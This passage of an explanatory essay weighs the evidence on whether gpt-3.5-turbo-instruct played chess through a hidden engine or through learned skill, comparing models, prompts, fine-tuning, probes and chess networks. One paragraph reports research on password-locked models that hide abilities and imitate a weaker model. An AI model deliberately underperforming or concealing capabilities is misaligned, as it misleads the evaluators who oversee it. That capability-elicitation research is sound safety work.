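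Even in Chess960, a bad result would be ambiguous. The PGN record has to state the unusual starting position. A hidden server that ignored this would set up the standard position and send Stockfish the wrong board. It could then return illegal moves from the first few turns, as a confused language model might. Only full-strength play would be very informative, and it would favour the hidden-engine explanation.

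## Why did this model play better than newer ones?

The experiments so far mostly compared gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with itself under different conditions. People who suspected an engine usually compared it with other models, and that comparison is their best argument. If language models learn chess from text, a more capable model from the same company should play at least as well, but GPT-4 was far worse at chess despite being better at most things. An engine attached only to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would explain the gap, while anyone who thinks the model learned to play has to explain why the others lack its skill.

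### Four OpenAI models

In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher also ran three other OpenAI models against Stockfish:

| Model | Type | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal reply | Rating, all games | Rating, legal games only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Completion | 439 | 16% | 1696 | 1743 |
| GPT-4 | Chat | 94 | 32% | 1305 | 1371 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 30 | 93% | None | None |
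| text-davinci-003 | Completion | 52 | 98% | None | None |

GPT-4 scored only 4.5 points in 94 games, so its rating is imprecise. Under the Elo formula, one more win would have raised that rating by about 35 points. But GPT-4 is rated nearly 400 points below gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so it should score about one point in every ten games against it. The gap is almost as wide in games without illegal moves, so illegal moves don't account for it. gpt-3.5-turbo finished two games without an illegal move and lost both. text-davinci-003 finished one and lost it in 16 moves.

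Acher called his results the first solid evidence that training a model for chat makes it worse at a well-defined problem. The table only partly supports this, because text-davinci-003, also a completion model, did worst of all, while GPT-4, a chat model, came second. So a completion interface isn't enough to make a model play well. Acher also suggested that the models' training data might differ, and noted that outsiders knew nothing about the data for either GPT-4 or gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

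The prompts also differed. The completion models received a PGN record to continue. When Acher tried this with the chat models, they tended to write explanations instead of moves, so he told them they were top grandmasters and sent each move as a separate message, labelling both players' moves as the user's. GPT-4 was rated 1305 with that prompt, and a better prompt might have produced a higher rating.

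### Thirteen models against the weakest Stockfish

Dynomight's comparison in November 2024 made the contrast look even sharper because it included models from several companies. As Hackaday reports, Dynomight told every model that it was a chess grandmaster and asked for its next move in standard notation. For the open models, whose weights anyone can download, the test program restricted the output to legal moves. OpenAI's service didn't fully support such restrictions, so its models got ten tries to give a legal move instead. The open models therefore never lost a game through an illegal move, but the legal moves they chose were bad.

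If the weakest Stockfish is rated 1320, the lowest rating on its official scale, a player rated 1750 should score about 92% against it. GPT-4, which Acher rated 1305, should score about 48%. Yet Willison, summarizing the comparison, calls most of the models terrible at chess, except gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Either OpenAI's chat models had become worse at chess since GPT-4, or something about the request made them play worse.

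Rauno lists the four explanations that Dynomight proposed:

- Base models, meaning models that have had no instruction or chat training, can play chess if they are large enough, but instruction training destroys the skill.
- OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
- Some versions of the transformer, the network design that these models share, are better suited to chess.
- Different kinds of training data compete, presumably so that a model gets good at chess only if chess makes up enough of its training text.

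The results from open models are hard to explain by instruction training alone. Dynomight found that the gap between base and chat models was much smaller for other companies' models than for OpenAI's. If the open base models could hardly play to begin with, chat training had little skill to destroy. But a commenter on Rauno's post noticed that Dynomight had given the base models an instruction instead of the usual text to complete, so some of them may have been better at chess than they looked.

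Training on human feedback doesn't necessarily ruin a model's chess either. Hackaday used OpenAI's description of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to link it to InstructGPT, a type of model that OpenAI tunes heavily with such feedback. Hackaday concluded that instruct models play better because they are tuned to follow instructions. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since OpenAI also trains its chat models to follow instructions, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well in 2023 when it was just continuing a game record.

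### Chess games in the training text

The best evidence about training data comes from an OpenAI paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which studied whether a weak model can usefully supervise a stronger one and used chess puzzles as one of its test tasks. According to an appendix, GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and only games between players rated 1800 or higher. Pretraining is the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. Somebody at OpenAI evidently chose to include chess games in it and selected them by playing strength.

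Willison thinks this explains why, as of November 2024, no model from another company had shown any talent for chess. It would also help explain why an OpenAI text predictor might play like a decent club player. But the cutoff doesn't predict a rating of 1800, because that is the minimum rating of the players in the data. A perfect imitator of those players would be stronger than 1800, and an imperfect one could be weaker than the perfect one by any amount.

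Burns and colleagues also tested base models from the GPT-4 family on 5,000 of the puzzles, which they had kept out of training. They gave each model the moves leading up to a puzzle and checked whether its next move was correct. Without training on puzzles, larger models did better than smaller ones. They considered this a strong baseline because the models had already seen chess games in pretraining. Additional training on easy puzzles raised the average score but didn't help with puzzles rated 2000 or higher.

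This would be unlikely with a hidden engine, which would solve about the same share of puzzles whatever the model's size. It also suggests that OpenAI had other models with some chess skill that customers could not use, because it sold only the chat version of GPT-4. The researchers worked for OpenAI, which was suspected of hiding an engine, but they were using chess to compare weak and strong models, and a secret engine would have made their experiment worthless.

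Burns and colleagues wrote about GPT-4's training data, and their study did not include GPT-3.5, according to a footnote, so applying their statement to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is an inference. OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct about six months after GPT-4 and could have used the same collection of games for both. Having less chess in its training text could explain why the older text-davinci-003 failed. Neither the shared collection nor the older model's smaller share of chess is documented.

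A commenter on Hackaday's article wrote that "that specific model" had trained on millions of games above some rating threshold, but couldn't find a source. The commenter may well have been remembering the statement about GPT-4. Another comment, on Rauno's post, said chess made up perhaps 1% to 4% of the documents in OpenAI's training data, also without a source.

In Carlini's puzzle experiment, invented move histories roughly halved the model's success. Carlini suggested that the model was imitating beginners. That is less likely if OpenAI did use the same filtered games, because players rated above 1800 rarely give away a queen for nothing. The model would have had to learn beginners' habits from other text. The other explanation, that strange moves made the model lose track of the pieces, doesn't have this difficulty.

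More chess data can't be the whole explanation, however. GPT-4 had the games and still managed only 1305 in Acher's test.

### Did chat training damage the skill or hide it?

One way chat training could make a model worse at chess is by overwriting what the model uses to follow a game. Chat training adjusts the same weights that store what the model learned in pretraining, and if the chat examples contain little chess, nothing in the training preserves that ability. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

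Alternatively, the weights that matter for chess may survive, but the chat format doesn't bring them into use. In pretraining, the model learned that a list of moves continues with another move. In a chat, the list is part of a user's message, and the model has to start a new message as a helpful assistant. It may treat this as a conversation about chess, where the next move need not be good.

If newer models still have the skill but don't show it, a better prompt should recover some of it immediately, and a small amount of further training should recover more. If the skill was damaged, it should return only as the models relearn it.

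*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a post written before most people knew about gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, argued that ChatGPT's chess skill was hidden. Videos of ChatGPT making illegal moves were popular at the time, but according to the post, the same chatbot played at a rating of around 1000 with the right prompt. Although that is far below 1750, a player rated 1000 knows how the pieces move.

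Researchers have also hidden skills in language models on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models that show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the abilities in full without the password, and training on one hidden ability could bring back others. A model can therefore look incompetent in ordinary use while keeping nearly all of a skill. But the researchers designed this lock, and ordinary chat training might not hide a skill as cleanly.

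### One block of moves or a series of messages

*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), a post from a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports a direct test of gpt-3.5-turbo. The experimenters collected about 6,000 human games from Lichess, 500 games between different levels of Stockfish and 300 games by OpenAI's models. They stopped each game at a random point and asked the model for the next move.

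One group of prompts presented the whole game so far as a single block of text, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nc3". The other presented each move as a separate message, alternating between the user and the assistant. Both formats contain the same information, and a human player could easily switch between them.

Small changes in wording had large effects even before any further training. Among the prompts that nearly always produced something in the form of a chess move, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to a little over 25%. The last column below shows what such rates would mean for a whole game, assuming that the risk is the same on every move:

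| Model and prompt | Illegal moves | Chance of 40 legal moves in a row |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as White | about 0.1% | 96% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as Black | about 0.25% | 90% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, best prompt | about 5% | 13% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, worst of these prompts | just over 25% | about 1 in 100,000 |

If 5% of moves were illegal, about 87% of 40-move games would contain at least one illegal move, which is close to Acher's result of 28 out of 30 games for the same model.

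Some of the changes that mattered look trivial. Repeating the task at the end of the user's message helped a lot, and adding three sample moves to the instructions did a lot of harm. One sample was miswritten as "aRxd3#" instead of "Raxd3#", so the harm may not extend to examples in general. Telling the model to play at a 2000 level made very little difference.

The experimenters then fine-tuned the model, training it further on this one task. They used a best-of-N method, in which a model typically proposes several moves for each position and trains on the best one. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect of the wording, and models trained on single blocks made similar moves whatever the original wording. The format still had an effect, as models trained on alternating messages made more illegal moves and disagreed more.

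None of the fine-tuned models played legally as often as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The experimenters concluded that, with every prompt they tried, either the chat format or the chat training made the model play worse. But with the best prompts, they couldn't confidently distinguish the chat model's average loss per move, a measure of move quality, from that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. This comparison included only positions in which every version had made a legal move, which excluded many of the difficult ones.

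This evidence is consistent with the chat format partly hiding the model's chess skill, but it doesn't rule out some damage to that skill. The post's original title, *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, was too broad, because more training on alternating messages might have closed the gap just by giving the model more practice with an unfamiliar layout.

The same experiment partly tests whether Acher's header encouraged the model to reply "1-0" to end lost games as Black. The header for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct always gave the win to the model's side. Its illegal-move rates for both colours were below Acher's overall 0.3%, even though the experiment used a temperature of 1 and Acher had found more illegal replies at higher temperatures. This is consistent with the header having had that effect, but the comparison is loose because the positions came from other people's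 games.

### Getting GPT-4o to repeat the game

A week after the original comparison, Dynomight published a follow-up about GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI chat model. By changing the prompt, Dynomight got it to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, according to Willison. Two changes helped most:

- Dynomight added three examples, each with an input and a legal move as the expected answer.
- Dynomight had GPT-4o write out all the previous moves before giving its own, a trick called "regurgitation".

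A language model predicts each piece of text from everything before it, including what it has just written. When GPT-4o repeated the game, which was already in its prompt, its next move came directly after a list of moves, much as it would in a PGN file. This made the chat model work much like a completion model. Willison's related explanation is that repeating the moves helps the model reconstruct the state of the board.

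This result counts against Dynomight's theory about network designs, at least for GPT-4o, because the network stayed the same when the prompt changed. It also counts against the theory that chat training destroys the skill. Three examples in a prompt can't teach a model to play chess, so GPT-4o must have had most of the skill already.

A combination of causes can therefore explain the main differences between models. OpenAI put selected chess games into its pretraining data, which would set its models apart from other companies' models. Its chat format then made it hard to get good chess out of them, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the only recent OpenAI model that customers could use without that format. The remaining gap between it and GPT-4o could be due to damage from chat training, a prompt that still wasn't ideal, or different amounts of chess in the data.

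The main weakness in the evidence is still the lack of a comparison between the same OpenAI model before and after chat training. OpenAI could have run this comparison, but outsiders could compare only finished products, which may also have differed in size and training data.

### What the engine explanation has to add

A hidden engine could explain why one model played well while many others played badly, but only if OpenAI made some odd choices. OpenAI would have had to connect the engine to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct but not to GPT-4 or gpt-3.5-turbo, which it was selling at the same time. If the company wanted to look good at chess, ChatGPT was the obvious place for an engine, because people were already making videos about how badly it played.

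In crescit_eundo's thread, swiftcoder suggested that OpenAI might then have lost interest and never added the special case to later models. That is plausible, since companies often abandon features. But if it is true, GPT-4o had no engine, and its improvement with better prompts must have come from the model. An OpenAI language model could then play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct without an engine, which would leave much less reason to suspect one in the older model.

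The other possibility is that the engine was still there in GPT-4o and the new prompts switched it on. A program on OpenAI's servers might scan the model's output for a list of moves and insert the next one, which would explain why repeating the game helped. But the program would have to do nothing when a user simply asks for a chess move, as nearly everyone would, and respond only after a trick that Dynomight found by experiment. Most of the people OpenAI wanted to impress with the engine would therefore never see it work.

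It is also unclear why three examples would help if a hidden engine chose the moves. The examples contain no information about the current position, and any software that could read the game with them could read it without them. They might make the program more likely to recognise chess, but that is another assumption, added only to fit this result. A text predictor, however, often does better on all kinds of tasks when it has seen a few examples of what comes next.

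The follow-up doesn't rule out a hidden engine in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. GPT-4o played almost as well but didn't match it, so GPT-4o may have learned to play moderately well while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct used an engine. But an engine would now have to explain only the gap between the two models, and a gap of that size has several ordinary explanations.

### Training a model for chess on purpose

OpenAI may also have deliberately made gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct good at chess by training it on more games or better ones. The company had some reason to pay attention to chess, since its public collection of evaluations included a chess test. In gregorymichael's Hacker News thread, one participant imagined that someone preparing the model's data had spare time and arranged for it to predict only the winning player's moves. In that scenario, nobody did the same for later models, so they lacked the skill.

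This would be special treatment, and it would make the model a poor example of what language models learn from ordinary text, though its play would still be learned. The documented special treatment is milder and was not unique to the model that played well. Burns and colleagues reported that the chess games used to train GPT-4 were limited to those by players rated 1800 or higher. They also noted that these games contain the moves people played, which were not always the best ones.

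If the model had trained only on winners' moves, it should be noticeably worse at predicting losers' moves. Slatton's observation that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could predict Stockfish's punishing replies doesn't test this, because Stockfish was winning those games. A tester could have taken unpublished games between evenly matched players, left out the obvious blunders, and compared how often the model predicted the eventual winner's moves and the loser's.

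## Can a language model learn to play this well with no engine running?

The reader who offered to bet on a hidden engine argued that a language model should not be able to play a good game past the opening. Outsiders can't inspect gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to check this. But researchers have published the weights of several smaller networks that play chess, so anyone can test the claim by running them on a computer with no engine installed.

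### Sixteen million games and nothing else

Adam Karvonen, who ran the 150 automated games against Stockfish in 2023, also trained two networks, with 25 million and 50 million weights, which he describes in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. He trained them on 16 million human games from Lichess, written in PGN. The networks read and wrote one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 32 characters. Karvonen gave them no rules, no board and no judgement of any move. Training only adjusted the weights to make the next character of each game more likely. Training the larger network took 38 hours on four graphics cards.

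After training, 99.8% of the larger network's moves were legal. At that rate, the network has about a 92% chance of making 40 moves without an illegal one. It scored 64% against Stockfish at Skill Level 0, which Karvonen rated at about 1300, so its own rating would be near 1400 by the Elo formula. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper about a chess network that follows written instructions on style, gives Karvonen's network a rating of 1873, also against Stockfish. The network would be clearly weaker than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1400 but at least as strong at 1873. Because the two ratings differ by almost 500 points, neither is strong evidence of how well the network plays.

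Karvonen used Stockfish both as the opponent and to decide unfinished games. The network could process only 1,023 characters, or about 92 moves by each side, so Karvonen stopped games after 90 and gave the win to whichever side Stockfish evaluated as more than a pawn ahead.

He also checked whether the network was reciting games from its training data, which is impossible to check for a closed model. By the tenth turn, all 100 games in a random sample differed from every one of the 16 million training games. By the rule of three, at most about 3% of the network's games could still have matched a training game at that point. The network may have recalled its openings from memory, but it had to find later moves some other way.

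### Reading the board from inside the network

To keep making legal moves in new games, a network presumably must track the pieces. Toshniwal and colleagues had tested whether a network could locate them. In 15% of the moves in the training text, they added a letter for the kind of piece that moved. When they then ended a list of moves with "N", the network had to continue with the square of a knight. After training on 200,000 games, it always named a square holding a piece of the right kind that could legally move.

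Karvonen used linear probes, which read the network's internal activity instead of its output. For square i and layer l of the network, the probe is:

P(i, l) = softmax(A(l) · W(i, l))

A(l) is the list of 512 numbers that layer l produces as the network processes the game. W(i, l) is a 512 × 13 grid of weights that Karvonen fitted separately for each square i and layer l. Multiplying them gives 13 scores, one for an empty square and one for each of the six piece types in each color. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

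A linear probe can only weigh numbers and add them up, so if it can read the board, the network must already have done most of the computation needed to get from the moves to the position. A more powerful classifier might do that computation itself from a record of the moves.

Karvonen fitted the probes on 10,000 games from outside the network's training data and tested them on another 10,000. The best probes identified 99.6% of squares correctly. Probes on a network with random weights identified 74.7%, presumably because many squares are empty or usually hold the same piece. If the errors were independent, the best probes would get all 64 squares right about 77% of the time.

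The board was easiest to read at the twelfth of the larger network's 16 layers. Karvonen guesses that the network first works out the board and a range of possible moves, then chooses among those moves in the last few layers.

### Erasing a piece

A probe can also pick up information that a network contains but never uses. Karvonen therefore changed the internal board to see whether the moves changed with it. He did this in 5,000 positions:

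1. He let the network pick a move and noted which piece it was about to move, for example a pawn on c2.
2. He removed that pawn from a copy of the board, but left the PGN text as it was.
3. He subtracted the pattern that the c2 probe associates with "my pawn" from the network's activity.
4. He drew five new moves from the network and checked whether they were legal on the altered board.

In symbols, the third step replaces the activity x with x + αp, where p is the pattern from the probe and α sets the size and sign of the change. The table gives the share of legal moves for the larger network:

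| Network | Legal on the original board | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Piece erased internally | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The unchanged network usually tried to move the pawn that Karvonen had taken off the altered board, so only 40.5% of its moves were legal there. After Karvonen erased the pawn inside the network, 92% were legal, although the text still contained the pawn. The network also began to make mistakes on the original board, such as moving a queen to c2, where its own pawn still stood. Both changes make sense if the network chooses its moves using the internal board that the probes found.

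The erasure also made the other pawns less distinct. Karvonen tried various strengths for the change and reported the best result. When he searched for a strength in each position separately, about 98% of the model's moves were legal, but that is an upper limit because he kept whichever strength worked.

### Why random openings made the network play badly

Karvonen's networks also kept an estimate of how good the players were. A probe could tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights. The network was never given the ratings, but strong and weak players make different moves, so an estimate of skill helps to predict the next one.

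To turn this estimate up or down, Karvonen averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak ones, and added or subtracted the difference while the network played. The scores below are against Stockfish's lowest level, over 5,000 games for each setting, with a draw as half a point:

| Start of the game | Skill turned down | Unchanged | Skill turned up |
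|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

When games opened with random moves, the skill probe classified 99.4% of them as played by weak players. The network then continued as weak players would, though it could play better. Raising the skill estimate restored much of the lost performance.

Carlini had suggested the same cause when gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved only half as many puzzles after an absurd history. Karvonen's result shows that this mechanism operates in at least one network trained on chess text. It may not explain everything, because 43.2% is still far below 69.6%. Some random openings leave the network in a bad position, and strange moves may also make the pieces harder to track.

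### What this proves about a closed model

Karvonen's networks show that next-character prediction can produce legal, purposeful chess in new positions, so sceptics can no longer argue that such play is impossible. In the odds formula from earlier, this raises the probability of seeing such games if the model has learned to play.

Karvonen's networks don't show what was running on OpenAI's servers in September 2023, because a company can use an engine even for something a network could learn. They were also trained only on chess, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had to learn it alongside everything else in its training text. The larger model had far more capacity to learn both, and if OpenAI trained it on the same selected games as GPT-4, it had plenty of chess to learn from. These are reasons to expect that the model learned to play, but a sceptic who distrusts OpenAI could accept them all and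 still suspect an engine.

### Stronger networks that don't search

Several small networks have reached chess ratings well above 1800 without search.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind took positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations. They trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these evaluations from the position and the move. During play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program picks the move with the highest estimate without working through the opponent's replies.

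Its rating depends heavily on the opponents. It reached 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs there. *CHSM8* puts it at 2505 against Stockfish, and *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) gives 2750. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the Lichess gap may arise because people resign lost positions that a program would keep playing, the two groups rarely meet, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cites the gap and avoids calling such networks "grandmaster" because the word "outruns the evidence". Even the lowest figure is about 500 points above gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's.

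Ruoss and colleagues also tested OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. It was rated 1755 against programs on Lichess, close to Acher's 1750, and solved 66.5% of 10,000 puzzles. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind chess program, solved 56.1% when it used only its move-choosing network, with no search. OpenAI's model was therefore well within the range of networks that choose moves without search.

In the DeepMind result, an engine did choose some of the moves. In completely won positions, the network rated many moves as equally winning and sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all had an estimated winning chance above 99%, the program checked this with Stockfish and then played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. Ruoss and colleagues disclose this, and it affects only how the network finishes games it is already winning, but it probably prevented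 some draws and raised the rating a little.

Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, started from a general language model, a Llama model with 1.3 billion weights, instead of an untrained network. They trained it further to predict Stockfish's best move in the same collection of positions. The model found that move in about 0.6% of test positions before this training and about 58% afterwards. After the training, 99.91% of its moves were legal. They estimated its rating at 2630 from 1,000 games against each Stockfish level from 0 to 10.

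The Llama model received the position as a FEN line and a list of the legal moves, so its legality rate is weaker evidence than Karvonen's. A network that Junkin and Nathanson trained on PGN is a closer match for the 2023 games. It was rated about 500 points lower, but still above 2100. However, it played only as White and learned from games in which a full-strength Stockfish had White.

They also found that the Llama model couldn't learn the task at all with its normal tokens, which sometimes merged two neighbouring pieces, such as a pawn and a king, into one unit, so they had to feed it single characters. This supports the suspicion of Pleiss and his co-authors that general language models sometimes misread FEN before they choose a move.

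### Can a network look ahead without a search program?

These networks produce a move in a fixed number of steps, with no program that tries moves and takes them back. At least one of them still does some looking ahead within those steps.

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network alone still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It handles each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model handles tokens, so the researchers could examine or alter its activity one square at a time.

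The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the best move, then copied Leela's activity for one square from the altered position into the original. Overwriting the square where Leela's own piece would land on its next turn, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, this typically cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%, while overwriting the most sensitive of the unrelated squares cut it only to about 37%.

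Jenner's team also found a component that carries information from that future square to the square of the immediate move. Blocking this connection, a single number out of about 1.5 million, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could also identify Leela's move after next with 92% accuracy.

Jenner's team deliberately chose hard puzzles with one clear solution, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh half-move, where the signal was weak. Leela also seemed to consider more than one line of play. Its look-ahead varied greatly with the type of position, including whether checkmate was near.

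Leela can find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela would have chosen at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the right answer and the final layers replaced it, usually with a quieter move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The network still represented the future moves, and when the researchers steered it away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

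Carlini saw gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solve a puzzle rated 2600 and fail a simple one. A network with no engine attached can do the same, so failing an easy puzzle is poor evidence about how a player works. We don't know whether OpenAI's model looked ahead internally. Evidence from Leela may not apply to it, because Leela takes a board as input and was built for chess.

A language model can also look ahead by writing out possible continuations before it moves. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games. They then had a trained model write out several ways each position might continue, and used these as examples of reasoning before a move. Finally, they rewarded the models for solving puzzles. On hard puzzles, this raised the probability of some correct moves that the models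 had given almost no chance, but also of some wrong ones. The models learned to consider more moves without looking much deeper, and still struggled with lines of more than five moves. The models generated all the candidate lines themselves, without a search program.

### Is it only pattern-matching?

Tang, who is unimpressed by language models that have learned chess, trained a network called KinGPT to show that a good puzzle score can mean little. KinGPT has only 25 million weights and was trained on 13.4 million positions paired with their best moves, nearly all of them from the Lichess puzzle collection. It found the right move in 84.6% of positions from checkmate puzzles, compared with 27.9% for ChessGPT-Base, which has more than a hundred times as many weights.

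KinGPT also outscored C1-4B, a four-billion-weight model that explains its moves, by 70.3% to 53.6% across 20 kinds of puzzle. That comparison is looser because the models were tested on different samples of puzzles. Tang concludes that chess-trained language models get high scores largely by pattern-matching, and that the scores don't show that they understand the game.

His best evidence is a second version of KinGPT, which he trained on 54,681 positions from games between versions of Stockfish. It found the right move in 2.2% of the same puzzle positions, and only 28.3% of its answers were valid moves. Training on good chess from one source evidently didn't prepare it for positions from another. But this version also had about 245 times less training data than the first, so the kind of position may not have been the main problem.

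We can't infer how KinGPT works from its small size, either. Karvonen's smaller network also has 25 million weights, and probes could read the board from it with 99.1% accuracy. Tang compared his networks' answers but didn't look inside the networks, so KinGPT may have learned surface patterns, an internal board or some of each.

Pattern-matching would matter for Eriksson's argument with LeCun and Marcus about whether language models can reason, but it makes no difference to whether an engine supplied the moves. Training stores patterns in the model's weights, so the model can use them with every other program switched off.

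### When an engine does the teaching

Tang describes training on engine-chosen moves as compiling the engine's signal into the weights, which is a fair description of KinGPT, the DeepMind network and the Llama model. Stockfish ran for the equivalent of 8,864 days to label DeepMind's data, so it would be misleading to say the network learned chess without an engine.

But the network plays without an engine, apart from the help in won positions. It is like a student who has studied with Stockfish for years and then plays a tournament without a computer. The student's moves may look like Stockfish's, but will also include mistakes that Stockfish wouldn't make. DeepMind's largest network was rated 2299 in a tournament where its teacher, Stockfish, was rated 2711 with 50 milliseconds per move.

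Leela's network was trained in a similar way. Its training games came from the full engine, and the network learned to predict how often the search program had examined each move. The network therefore retains some of the search's results even when the search is switched off. The moves in a human database come from people, though some of them will have prepared with engines.

If OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on engine games, then, its play would still be learned.

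### Queen, a language model with a chess network inside

In October 2026, a Princeton group made the distinction between language models and chess engines even less clear. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) joined a Leela network with 240 million weights to SmolLM3, a general language model with about three billion, and called the result Queen. *Chessformer* (2026) describes the family of networks that the Leela part comes from, and reports that full engines using one of them beat fields that included Stockfish in several top computer tournaments.

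When Queen receives a position, the Leela network processes it first, without Leela's search program running. Extra connecting layers then feed the network's internal activity into the language model at every second layer. This activity contains much more information than a suggested move. The language model writes an analysis ending in a recommended move.

At first the language model couldn't interpret that activity. The researchers kept both networks fixed and trained the connection on questions whose answers a program could check, such as which pieces stand on the g-file, or which pieces attack d5 after a given series of moves. The joined model learned to answer at least 96% of each kind correctly. The researchers then showed it about 8,400 analyses written by GPT-5.6-Sol, a large OpenAI model, to teach it the format.

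The model then went through seven rounds of self-improvement. In each round, it suggested three moves in a position and analysed what would happen after each. A second language model merged these analyses into one, which became training text for the next round. Stockfish supplied the numerical evaluations and replaced the worst suggestion when all three were mistakes. The researchers also discarded analyses whose main line Stockfish rated worse than the original.

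Queen's rating rose from 1782 before these rounds to 2697 after them, well above the leading general-purpose language models in the same test. The researchers compare this with 2730, the median grandmaster's Lichess rating in fast chess. Each of Queen's ratings comes from only 32 games, four against each of eight engines rated from 1978 to 2865. Under the Elo formula, 2697 corresponds to about 22 points out of 32, and chance alone could move the rating by roughly 160 points either way, so Queen might be somewhat stronger or weaker than the median grandmaster.

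The Leela network by itself is still stronger than Queen. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the gap to how hard it is to put what the network has learned into words.

The researchers removed the Leela network from an early version of Queen and gave the language model a written list of the pieces instead. Its rating fell from 1782 to 514, and the share of tactical puzzles in which its first move wasn't a mistake fell from 73.9% to 9.7%.

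The early version of Queen scored 514 without Leela, which marks a player too weak for the test to measure, so the score isn't a precise measure of the language model's own strength. The paper gives the same 514 to C1-4B, which lost all 32 of its games. The finished Queen might do better without Leela than the early version did, since it had seven more rounds of training. The early version also fell to 514 when the researchers kept Leela but skipped the training on board questions, so the language model needed both the chess network and practice in reading it.

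Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether Queen was just repeating Leela's choice. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, Queen chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time, which rules out plain copying. But when several moves are about equally good, a small disturbance is enough to change the choice, so the disagreement doesn't show that the language model contributes much chess knowledge of its own.

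### A test for calling the play the model's own

One test covers all of these cases. The tester decides which weights count as the model and freezes them, then removes every other source of chess knowledge, including engines, search programs, move checkers and lists of legal moves. The model then plays the same opponents again. Any strength that remains is the model's own, and any drop is the amount the removed sources contributed.

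| System | Source of its chess training | Chess help while playing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen's networks | Human games | None | Own play |
| Shen and colleagues' models | Human games and puzzle solutions | None | Own play |
| KinGPT | Puzzle solutions and some Stockfish moves | None | Own play |
| Llama model | Stockfish's best moves | A list of legal moves | Own choice of move, with help on legality |
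| DeepMind's network | Stockfish's evaluations | Legal moves only, and Stockfish in won positions | Own play until the game is won |
| Queen | Leela, GPT-5.6-Sol and Stockfish | A Leela network within the model | Own play for the whole system, but not for the language model alone |

Whether Queen chooses its own moves depends on what counts as "the model". If the model is the whole set of weights, including Leela's, then Queen does choose its own moves. But Queen doesn't support the claim that a general language model has learned to play like a grandmaster, because the Leela network would then count as outside help. Queen's developers openly say that it contains this network. A company that sold such a system as an ordinary language model would mislead its customers, even though no engine was running.

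The test can also measure how much of a system's strength comes from the model itself. *CHSM8* reports that a chess model called ChessLFM is rated 1687 when it picks a move directly and 2001 when a program uses it to search three half-moves ahead, so the search adds 314 points. In LLM-Modulo, Stockfish helps to reject RedPajama's bad answers, and most of the model's correct moves would disappear without this help.

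Passing the test doesn't depend on where a model's training data came from, so it can't show that the model understands chess or learned to play from ordinary text. Running the test requires control over everything that runs between the position and the move. OpenAI could have tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct this way by loading the weights onto an isolated machine, but its customers couldn't because they had no way to switch anything off.

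## Do current reasoning models and agents choose their own moves?

Outsiders still can't switch off any chess engine that might be hidden behind a closed model. But most of today's strongest models are reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. Customers can usually adjust how much reasoning the model does, so testers can see whether its chess changes with the amount, which wasn't possible with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

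### How well the best models play

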